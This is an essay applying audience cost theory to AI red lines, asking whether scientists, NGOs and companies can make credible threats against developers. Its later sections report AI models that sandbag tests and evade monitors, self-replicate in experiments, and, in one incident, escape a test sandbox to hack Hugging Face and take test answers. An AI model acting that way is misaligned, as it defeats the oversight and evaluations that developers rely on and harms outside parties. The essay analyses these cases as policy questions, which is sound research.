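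The public did punish President Jimmy Carter in the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. At first most Americans opposed military action, and Carter's approval rating rose from 32 to 61 percent. By January, 58 percent thought he should have taken stronger action. He did not say publicly until 17 April 1980 that, if sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A rescue mission failed a week later, and no military strike followed. In June, 74 percent rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the election.

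Snyder and Borghard stress that the public wanted force before Carter threatened it, and that its impatience helped push him into the threat. They found no direct complaints that he had failed to do what he said, but they acknowledge that no pollster asked about it, which weakens this evidence. Carter's earlier warnings against harming the hostages or putting them on trial do seem to have worked. Snyder and Borghard think this was because Iran could leave the hostages alone more easily than it could release them.

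The Sino-Indian War of 1962, which India lost badly, is a doubtful example of a leader trapped by his own public statements. In September 1959 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his uncompromising letters to China about their disputed border. Public anger followed, and he reportedly told a colleague that he would lose his job if he gave up territory. But Nehru had favoured a hard line throughout. Snyder and Borghard argue that Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was the aggressor and expected to win, and that Nehru's credibility had little to do with it. He also dominated Indian politics so thoroughly that his stated fear of losing office is doubtful.

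The best evidence for audience costs comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union did so, and on 16 October Kennedy told his advisers, half joking, that he should have said "we don't care" the month before. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. His brother Robert later told him that he would have faced impeachment if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed.

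Even in the Cuban missile crisis, it is unclear which audience worried Kennedy. The only time one of his advisers used the word "audience", he meant the Soviets and the NATO allies. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw a domestic problem but thought it manageable because Kennedy had promised to act without saying how. Americans were already hawkish about Cuba, and Kennedy issued his September warning partly to calm them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have given American opinion little thought, so it is hard to argue that Kennedy's audience costs made him withdraw the missiles.

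### Replies to the critics

Kenneth Schultz, whose simulations had shown why large audience costs are hard to see, answered the critics in *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now* (2012). Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) that he has compared audience costs to dark matter, which physicists cannot see but infer from its effects. Snyder and Borghard had already challenged this defence. They argued that the theory works only if leaders run a real risk of punishment, and that some leaders do get caught making empty threats, so we should be able to see what happens to them.

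Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to measure audience costs indirectly. They fitted a model of bargaining to the record of international disputes and estimated how large audience costs would have to be to produce that record. When they raised a country's audience costs in the model, that country stood firm more often in 78 percent of the pairings, and its opponent conceded more often in 75 percent. Larger audience costs also gave countries an incentive to start conflicts. These results depend on the model describing disputes correctly, which is part of what the critics dispute.

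Some of the case evidence is weaker than it looks because leaders have reasons not to leave a record. Gartzke and Lupu point out that a president who planned to stir up public opinion to tie his own hands would be foolish to write this down, because the public would be less likely to react as he wanted if it learned of the plan. He might not even be fully aware of what he was doing. If historians find no such plan in the archives, that is therefore only weak evidence that he wasn't trying to tie his hands.

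The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached conclusions close to Snyder and Borghard's. He studied crises between great powers, at least one of them a democracy, that ended without war, and concluded that democratic leaders avoid tying their hands with public commitments and that their opponents pay little attention to the commitments they do make. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these two claims are hard to reconcile, because leaders would have no reason to avoid worthless commitments and opponents would have to be remarkably obtuse to ignore binding ones.

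Slantchev's dilemma can be avoided if leaders understand their own voters better than foreigners do, as Snyder and Borghard's remarks about psychology would suggest. Slantchev's use of Trachtenberg's own cases is more persuasive. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately roused nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. When Germany settled for less than it had demanded, its government suffered heavy political damage at home. Germany was not a democracy, but Slantchev points out that Fearon's model does not require one. The idea that democracies have larger audience costs was a separate hypothesis.

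Albert Wolf argues in a Modern War Institute article that a more recent leader, Israel's prime minister Ehud Olmert, suffered limited audience costs in 2006. Olmert had vowed to fight until Hezbollah released two captured soldiers, disarmed and left southern Lebanon. He did not achieve this, and Israelis overwhelmingly disapproved of his performance. He stayed in office by bringing another party into his coalition, but had little authority afterwards. Yet Olmert did go to war, so voters may have punished him for fighting it badly rather than for making an empty threat.

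*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* models a citizen who punishes retreats to improve leaders' incentives, and specifies how harsh the punishment should be. The citizen's best rule always makes re-election less likely for a leader who backs down than for one who leaves things alone. If war would do little harm, the citizen should still treat a leader who backs down better than one who fights. If war would do great harm, the citizen should treat backing down as worse than fighting, because a leader who would be punished heavily for retreating bargains from a stronger position and the result is peace. This answers the objection that such punishment would be irrational, but it doesn't show that voters follow the rule.

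### Obama's red line in Syria

The best-known recent test began at a press conference on 20 August 2012, when a reporter asked President Barack Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of them moving around or in use would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus. He did not say what he would do. By Snyder and Borghard's standards this was a vague threat, but the press and foreign governments took it as a promise of military action.

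On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429 and blamed the Syrian government. Obama prepared air strikes. Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part, and on 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress for approval first. Congress looked likely to refuse. On 4 September he told reporters, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," by which he meant the treaty against chemical weapons.

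Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Obama never carried out the strikes.

Polls by the Pew Research Center suggest that most Americans were relieved. At the end of August, 48 percent opposed air strikes and 29 percent supported them. Opposition rose to 63 percent in early September, while Obama was making his case for the strikes. Later, 67 percent approved of his decision to postpone them and pursue the Russian proposal, and 23 percent disapproved. Wolf defends audience cost theory, but he also treats Syria as a case in which the public largely approved of a leader who abandoned his red line.

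This fits Snyder and Borghard's account well, since the public did not want to use force and was happy when Obama did not. It also resembles the experiments in which a president cites new information, because the Russian offer gave Obama a better option than simply backing down. The polls cannot show whether he would have been still more popular if he had never mentioned a red line. Many politicians and commentators did attack him for inconsistency, but plenty of them had wanted him to intervene anyway.

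The red line partly worked as a threat. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and materials. The last of these left the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 inspectors had confirmed that the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed. It is hard to believe that Syria would have given up the stockpile without the prospect of American strikes. The threat had this effect even though Obama's domestic audience made him less likely to carry it out, as British opinion had done to Eden.

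But Syria had not declared everything. International investigators found that government forces dropped chlorine on several towns in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. President Trump, who had drawn no comparable red line, responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. That strike did not end chemical attacks either. A year later a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to the weapons programme. Bombing Syria in 2013 might not have prevented the later attacks, particularly as a limited strike might have left the 1,300 tonnes in place.

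### Reputation abroad

Critics of Obama's decision often worried less about his poll ratings than about America's reputation for resolve, meaning what countries such as Russia, Iran and China believed about its willingness to act on its threats. When Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, some of these critics blamed his handling of Syria. Others pointed out that Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when the American president was George W. Bush, whom few people considered reluctant to use force.

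Scholars have argued for decades about whether backing down does this kind of damage. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that it mostly does not, because people tend to attribute behaviour they like to circumstances and behaviour they dislike to character. An adversary wants its opponent to back down, so when that happens it will say the opponent had no choice, and won't assume the opponent will back down next time. An ally that wanted the country to stand firm is disappointed and may decide that the country is unreliable. On this account, a country can get a reputation for weakness among its friends but rarely among its enemies.

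Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by examining what decision-makers said to one another in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Cuba. He found that they judged a threat by whether the other side had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and seldom by whether it had kept its word before. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took his threats no less seriously, because Soviet military power was growing.

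The Munich agreement of 1938 is the usual counter-example. Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia, and in August 1939 Hitler told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were "little worms". Press argues that the wider German discussions focused on the military balance, but Hitler's judgement was the one that counted.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo objected in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Mercer and Press had looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong stage. Reputation should matter most before a crisis begins, when a government is deciding whether to challenge a country. A country with a strong reputation will face few challenges, and those who challenge it anyway will have other reasons to think they can win. By the time officials meet during a crisis, they have already taken reputation into account and will talk about troops and interests.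 Fearon had made the same argument about visible military strength.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used statistics on international disputes to count challenges, rather than studying meetings. They found that countries which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their test is better suited to the question, but countries may back down because they are weak or care little about the issue, and others may challenge them for the same reasons. They controlled for measurable differences such as military power. How much a government cares about a piece of territory is much harder to measure, and Press thinks this is a large part of what its rivals are trying to judge.

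## Whether an unenforceable red line is a threat at all

Every leader in these surveys and crises had armed forces to use or hold back. Scientists and NGOs have none, but that alone doesn't settle whether they can make an empty threat. Obama's critics accused him of failing to do what he said he would. Critics could accuse the issuers of an AI red line of the same failure only if the issuers had also said they would do something.

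### Five kinds of statement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling defined a threat as a claim that the speaker will respond to someone's conduct by doing something the speaker would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A landowner who tells a trespasser "come in and I'll shoot" is making a threat, because shooting the trespasser would get the landowner into serious trouble. Schelling called "come in and I'll call the police" a warning, because the landowner would be happy to make the call. A warning is believable without an audience cost, since the speaker will want to act anyway.

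Other writers use "warning" differently. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) borrows an example from Martin Gunderson in which a dancer tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. He is warning her if he says it will be an accident, and threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose. By the definitions used here, the warning is a prediction, because the dancer isn't announcing a decision. When newspapers report that scientists have warned about AI, they usually mean predictions of this kind.

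A speaker who makes a demand asks the listener to do something without committing to anything. A speaker who makes a pledge commits to conduct that the listener would welcome. A threat combines a commitment with a demand, because the speaker promises to act and tells the listener how to avoid it.

| Kind of statement | What a landowner might tell a trespasser | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Come in and I'll shoot." | The trespasser comes in and the landowner doesn't shoot |
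| Warning | "Come in and I'll call the police." | The landowner turns out not to want the police there |
| Prediction | "Come in and you'll fall down the old well." | The trespasser comes in and doesn't fall |
| Demand | "Keep out." | The trespasser ignores it |
| Pledge | "I'll put a cover on the well." | The landowner leaves the well open |

A landowner's "keep out" sign is a demand, and if people ignore it, the failure is entirely theirs. Nobody would call the landowner a bluffer, though they might think the sign was useless.

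### What the issuers actually said

The Beijing signatories first predicted that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Their red lines are demands, but the wording leaves out who must meet them, as in "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval. The roadmap that follows makes it clear that IDAIS meant governments and developers.

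Sentences like this resemble statutes, but a statute with no state to enforce it is only a demand. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* counts laws as threats in the broadest sense because a state stands ready to enforce them physically, and adds that only legislators have the authority to make them.

The signatories' most easily checked demand is that AI developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a company spends 5 percent, it has ignored the demand, but the signatories have not broken their word. They came closest to a threat when they proposed that countries with inadequate rules lose access to global markets, but they were asking governments to make that threat.

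The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* "urge governments to reach an international agreement", which is also a demand. The organisers support it with predictions, including a forecast that AI systems might be able to replicate on their own by late 2025, with 2027 as the median estimate. If the forecast is wrong, people may trust the organisers' predictions less, but the organisers won't have backed down from anything.

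The companies at Seoul pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stayed too high, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more detailed, setting "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model above the High threshold needs safeguards before release. For a model above the Critical threshold, OpenAI instructs itself to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

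Under a literal reading, the halt could be short, since specifying a safeguard takes less time than building one. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a company acting in good faith would not resume work with only a written plan. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept an internal safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

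Schelling saw that a unilateral promise could be rational. A country about to acquire an unbeatable surprise weapon might want to renounce it so that a frightened enemy would not attack first. But it is hard to make anyone believe such a promise. He thought that enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish and a way to find out whether punishment is due. Outsiders mostly learn what happens inside an AI company from the company itself.

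OpenAI has acted on its pledge at least in part. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. Whether an earlier model should already have triggered the pledge is disputed, but OpenAI clearly had work it could stop, while the Beijing signatories, as a group, had none.

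### The argument against an audience cost

The case that scientists and NGOs cannot incur an audience cost is short:

1. A speaker incurs an audience cost by failing to do something that the speaker publicly threatened to do.
2. The scientists and NGOs who declared AI red lines did not threaten to do anything themselves.
3. So when a developer crosses one of these lines, the issuers have not made an empty threat, and they incur no audience cost.

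The opening premise is a definition that not everyone uses. Snyder and Borghard complain that some scholars use "audience cost" for any public anger at a leader who fails to defend the nation's honour, even if the leader threatened nothing. Under that broader definition, scientists could incur an audience cost just by looking ineffectual.

The narrower definition is better here because it identifies the cost that could make a threat credible. Snyder and Borghard quote Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who describe a "committing threat" as one that creates a new commitment by staking something, such as honour or reputation, that the speaker will lose if the threat goes unfulfilled. A group of scientists may well have staked its reputation in Beijing, but it had no threatened action to carry out.

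The argument allows for other losses. Journalists might stop calling, or governments might conclude that the scientists exaggerate. But the theory of audience costs doesn't predict these losses, and we can't estimate their size from the surveys about presidents who abandoned threats.

### Removing the option to fight

Even if audiences did punish scientists when a developer crossed their line, that would not help the scientists deter anyone. In the worked example, letting the other side win was worth −2 to the speaker and fighting was worth −5. Suppose the other side is an AI developer who gains 3 by crossing the line and loses 10 if the speaker punishes it.

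| | Government with an audience cost of 4 | Scientists with an audience cost of 4 | Scientists with an audience cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the speaker of letting the crossing pass | −6 | −6 | −42 |
| Value to the speaker of punishing it | −5 | Not possible | Not possible |
| What the speaker does after a crossing | Punishes | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| Value to the developer of crossing | −7 | 3 | 3 |
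| What the developer does | Respects the line | Crosses it | Crosses it |

The government would rather punish the developer than face its own public, so the developer does not cross the line. The scientists have only one option, and an audience cost makes it worse for them without giving them another. The developer therefore still gains 3 by crossing the line, however large that cost is.

Schelling considered a milder version of this problem. In one of his games, a player commits to a move by accepting a penalty for choosing anything else. The penalty has to exceed 2 to change the player's choice, and a smaller one is "simply a loss". His player could accept a larger penalty, but for a speaker who cannot act, a penalty of any size is only a loss because it cannot change what the speaker does.

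People who cannot enforce a red line should still declare one, even if they expect to be humiliated, when they think a crossing could be catastrophic and that they might persuade someone. Suppose the scientists value a crossing at −2 and think there is a 60 percent chance of one if they stay silent. Their expected loss is 60 percent of 2, or 1.2. If they speak out and expect an audience cost of 4, their total loss from a crossing would be 6, so speaking out is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a crossing below 20 percent. That is a large reduction for a petition to achieve. But many signatories think a crossing could be catastrophic. If they value it at −200 instead of −2, the declaration only has to reduce the chance from 60 percent to a little under 59 percent.

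The speaker's embarrassment could directly influence the listener if the listener wants to prevent it. Schelling quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman on street salesmen who make claims that will look foolish unless a reluctant customer buys, and some customers buy to spare the salesman's feelings. An AI executive might likewise not want to embarrass a respected scientist, but it is hard to imagine this outweighing the value of a new model.

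### Signatories who could stop work

It is easier to argue that the issuers of red lines threatened nothing than that they are powerless. The signatories of the Global Call include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. If enough people like them refused to work on a model that crossed a red line, their company would struggle to build it.

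Schelling mentions Japanese railway workers who halted 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains by sitting on the tracks at more than 300 stations. They could stop the railway from running without being stronger than it. An AI company's senior researchers are in a similar position, at least while the company still depends on them.

It is hard to get enough employees to act together. Schelling imagined twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six men and can decide which six, but if they cannot agree on how to share the risk, there may be nobody willing to go first. Staff at an AI company risk only their jobs, but the company can probably replace the first few who refuse, and each employee would prefer somebody else to start.

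Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed that staff pressure had potential, but that most employees were far from using it. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. About 225 employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in an open letter quoted by The Decoder: "We hope our leaders will put aside their differences and stand together". By 10 March, nearly 900 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026). Some employees of the two companies also backed Anthropic in a court filing.

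The letter's appeal to company leaders was a polite demand. If the leaders had ignored it, the signatories could have kept working without breaking their word. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, did resign over the company's own deal with the Pentagon. If several hundred engineers had publicly promised to follow her, they would have been making a threat in Schelling's sense, since most of them would presumably have preferred to keep their jobs. Anyone who then stayed could have incurred an audience cost, so the company might have taken them seriously.

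Anthropic could enforce its own red lines by withholding its product, and it did so even though the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Its refusal began as a warning if the company preferred losing the contract to allowing the uses it had ruled out, but as a threat if it badly wanted the contract.

OpenAI said it shared these red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes OpenAI's ideas for enforcing them, which included having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models, and keeping the models in the cloud instead of installing them in weapons. A supplier can shut off access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can only object to how a customer uses a copy it has handed over.

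### Summits and threats on behalf of others

The governments at a summit do have power. The UK government presented the Seoul ministerial statement as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The ministers could break that promise, but they attached no penalty to the thresholds, so they had not threatened a punishment that they could later fail to impose.

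An issuer that makes no threat is protected from audience costs, whether it has little power to threaten, as with the scientists, or has the power but chooses not to use it, as with the ministers. A developer might still worry that a government would act, because governments sometimes punish companies without threatening them first. The summit adds to that worry only if it makes government action more likely.

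A few signatories of the Global Call hold public office, including Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, both members of the European Parliament. They can amend and vote on laws, but none can promise that a legislature will pass one. The former presidents and ministers who signed no longer have even that much formal power.

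Perhaps an issuer can threaten on behalf of someone more powerful. A child who says "my big brother will get you" seems to be threatening, and the listener may well be frightened. But if the brother doesn't come, the child has made a bad prediction, and the brother has broken his word only if he agreed to back the threat.

Schelling recognised that a speaker can commit to a punishment by handing the decision to someone who will want to carry it out, as a company does when it passes its legal claims to an insurer. This works because the company owned the claims. The Beijing signatories could not delegate the power to close a market because they never had it. If governments had authorised them to speak, crossing a red line would have tested whether those governments would keep their word.

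### When audiences hear a threat anyway

A more serious objection is that audiences may not read the text carefully. "Red line" is a diplomatic term that people associate with threats. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* groups it with the ultimatum as wording that signals a strong commitment and puts the speaker's reputation at stake. If audiences could read a threat of an air strike into Obama's vague remark about Syria, they might also read a threat of punishment into a scientist's demand.

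If listeners hear a red line as a promise to act, the scientists who signed it will suffer an audience cost even though they broke no promise, because the cost depends on what listeners think was promised. A signatory who protests that the statement was technically a demand may sound evasive. The distinction shows that an accusation of bluffing would be unfair, but people may still make it.

Still, a scientist's red line is harder to mistake for a threat than a president's. People could picture the air strikes that Obama did not order, but it is much less clear what Yoshua Bengio would do to a company whose model copied itself. Researchers could test this by repeating Tomz's experiment with a group of scientists in place of the president and asking respondents what they thought the scientists had threatened. The survey could also compare "red line" with a plainer phrase such as "safety limit".

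The misunderstanding would not help the issuers deter anyone either, because AI developers know that a university professor cannot shut down their data centres.

### NGOs that enforce rules themselves

NGOs can do more than make demands. *Enforcers Beyond Borders* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman, 2019) argues that scholars have wrongly treated enforcement as something only states do. At one end of the range it describes, NGOs monitor and investigate specific offenders so that the authorities can punish them. At the other, NGOs sue, bring private prosecutions or physically stop the offence, which has some effect even if no government responds.

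Greenpeace, for example, spent months establishing that a chemical plant in Cumbria was discharging illegal waste. In 1991 its activists blocked the plant's outflow pipe, and Greenpeace then successfully prosecuted the owner, Albright & Wilson, for releasing heavy metals into the Irish Sea. The Sea Shepherd Conservation Society has gone further by ramming whaling ships and destroying illegal nets.

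Investigation can work even against an unwilling government. The Wildlife Justice Commission gave Vietnam a 5,500-page file on wildlife traffickers, and the authorities did nothing. In July 2016 the commission presented the evidence at a public hearing in The Hague. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman credit this with arrests and prosecutions that disrupted nine major trafficking networks. They chose their cases to illustrate the idea, so we can't infer from them how often NGOs succeed. Greenpeace sued Norway over its contribution to climate change and lost in the Oslo District Court in 2018.

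Some NGOs already monitor AI companies. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog Midas Project. Both thought the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Calvin asked whether the company disputed this and whether it planned to put the required safeguards in place before continuing. Both organisations had endorsed the Global Call, but here they were holding OpenAI to its own promise, which is easier than arguing that it breached somebody else's red line.

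But they had little independent evidence. Environmental groups can track fishing boats by satellite and photograph poachers with cheap drones. A training run takes place on private computers inside a private building. The public learned how the attack on Hugging Face had begun because OpenAI disclosed it. An AI watchdog would need whistleblowers, inspection rights or a legal duty on companies to report incidents.

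Litigation requires a law to enforce. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Sharman limit their argument to binding law, because NGOs that want to uphold informal norms generally have to rely on persuasion and shaming. Scientists declared the Beijing red lines, but that did not make them law in any country. Some other AI rules are legally binding. Nolan notes that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to meet European requirements and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Where the law makes a company follow its own policy, an NGO that documents a breach can report it to a regulator.

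Going to court also requires standing, the legal right to bring a case. Environmental groups did not always have it. In Europe, the Aarhus Convention, which took effect in 2001, obliged national courts to let them challenge projects likely to harm the environment. AI groups would need similar rights, or would have to find someone an AI system had injured and support that person's case.

A non-binding red line might still matter indirectly in court. In 2015 the Urgenda Foundation persuaded a Dutch court to order the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The court based its decision on the duty of care in Dutch civil law and used international agreements to help decide what that duty required. A judge asked whether an AI developer had been careless might similarly look at what the industry promised in Seoul. The Beijing statement would be a weaker guide because it came from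 private individuals, while the agreements in the Dutch case came from governments.

Direct action like Sea Shepherd's seems a poor model for AI. Destroying a net stops that net from catching fish, but a company can usually keep copies of a model in several places, and breaking into a data centre would be a serious crime.

An NGO that gains the right to sue can then make an empty threat. If it announces that it will sue any developer who crosses a particular line, it commits itself to an expensive case that it might prefer to avoid. Developers then have a new reason to be careful, and the NGO's donors have a reason to be angry if one crosses the line and the NGO doesn't sue.

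## Deciding whether a line has been crossed

An NGO that had promised to sue if a red line was crossed would have to prove that it had been. A journalist who accused a company of breaking its pledge to halt would also need evidence. Such evidence is hard to get for most AI red lines because their wording is loose and there is no agreed way to measure the danger. A system may also have an ability that no one has yet seen it use.

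Doubt about the facts weakens a threat even when the speaker could carry it out. In the worked example, a leader needed an audience cost above 3 to prefer fighting to backing down, so a cost of 4 was enough. Suppose that only people who believe the line was crossed punish the leader, and that the audience cost is proportional to their number. If 70 percent of the audience is convinced, the cost falls to 2.8 and the leader backs down. A company can therefore get out of a halt pledge by keeping about a quarter of its audience unsure whether the line was crossed, without having to prove that its model is safe.

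### Ways to deny a crossing

Snyder and Borghard listed excuses available to a leader who has made a vague threat. AI companies have close equivalents.

| Excuse | A leader's version | An AI company's version |
|---|---|---|
| This is not what the line described | The missiles are not offensive ones | The model cannot do everything the threshold mentions |
| The response has already happened | Boycotting the Olympics was the response | The company has paused some work and added monitoring |
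| The response will come later | Retaliation will follow in due course | The company will decide once its review is complete |

Any of these excuses may be true. A company that asks for time to investigate may not know what its model did. The excuses work because outsiders usually can't tell whether they are true.

Companies can also rewrite the line, and the Seoul commitments allow this if the companies explain the change. In August 2026 OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's highest thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so there were good reasons to update it. But a company that wanted to escape its limits would also announce a revision at about this point.

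The Beijing lines depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". The line on deception forbids any system that can consistently mislead its designers about its ability to cross the other lines. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and could sometimes get past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. A critic could call this a crossing. OpenAI could reply that "sometimes" is not "consistently", and that the model did these things when testers pushed it to. The second reply is weaker, since the line concerns what a system is able to do.

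More careful wording would not solve the measurement problem. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail and estimate how likely each one is. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems, and that experts have not agreed on the best available way to model their risks. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

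A test can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but finding nothing may only mean that the test was too easy or badly designed. The result can also depend on whether the tester assesses the model alone or, as Jackson and colleagues prefer, the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces. If a model could attack a bank but the product built on it refuses to, the developer could say that the *system* lacks the ability.

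Companies have disputed whether they broke even their own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required at the High level of cyber risk. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also operate alone for long periods.

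OpenAI's framework mentions that condition in the column describing the risk, but not in the column listing the required safeguards. The framework also sets no High or Critical level for operating alone, so an outsider would struggle to show that a model had reached one.

### Self-replication

In December 2024, Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai, Yihe Fan and Min Yang of Fudan University in Shanghai released a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two models that anyone could download, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy ended up running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

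With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. But if the line concerns what a system is *able* to do, one success is enough to show that it has been crossed.

In a larger study published in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the team tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. Some of the 11 were built on models with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer. The researchers also described cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction.

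The Beijing statement says that no system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the main experiment, the researchers gave a form of approval by telling the models to replicate, and a form of assistance by giving them a suitable computer and the software to control it. A defender of Meta or Alibaba could therefore deny that the models had crossed the line. This defence is rather weak, because once instructed, the models did the copying alone, and they would have needed the same skills if the instruction had come from a criminal or another AI system.

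The better objection is that the experiment did not test the abilities that would make self-replication dangerous. A model that copies its own files on a computer where it already has permission to do so has done something a short program could do. To spread beyond human control, it would have to get its files out of a protected data centre, find and pay for other computers, and keep running while people tried to stop it. The Fudan models probably did cross the Beijing line as written, but the signatories were presumably worried about this much harder kind of replication.

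In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain money and computing power, steal its own files, install itself elsewhere and stay there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in nine groups. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, for instance, but struggled with identity checks. The institute concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

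By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates above 60 percent for two leading models on its replication tests. It still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. Neither the 2024 announcement nor these results came with an agreed score at which the line would count as crossed.

No government appears to have treated the Fudan result as a breach. At the Paris AI summit, two months after the paper came out, governments issued a statement that set no threshold for replication, although ministers at the earlier Seoul summit had named it as a possible source of severe risk. Even the organisers of the Global Call, nine months after the paper, treated autonomous replication as something still to come. If they had accepted the Fudan team's claim, they could have told the UN that developers had already crossed a red line.

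OpenAI's framework would not have required a halt either. It lists autonomous replication as a subject for research and suggests responding by moving it into the group of capabilities that have thresholds.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Beijing line

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to do so. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some of the models got online and broke into Hugging Face because they suspected it held the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

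The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried it out.

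The Beijing line on cyberattacks rules out any system able to carry them out autonomously and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Nobody disputes that the Hugging Face hack was a cyberattack, but whether it was autonomous depends a little on what one thinks the models had been told to do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that the agent had not gone rogue, since it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, answered that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

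Hobbhahn's reading fits the red line better. If an employee is told to pass an exam and burgles the examiner's office, the employee has acted on their own initiative. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself described "dangerous actions that no human directed".

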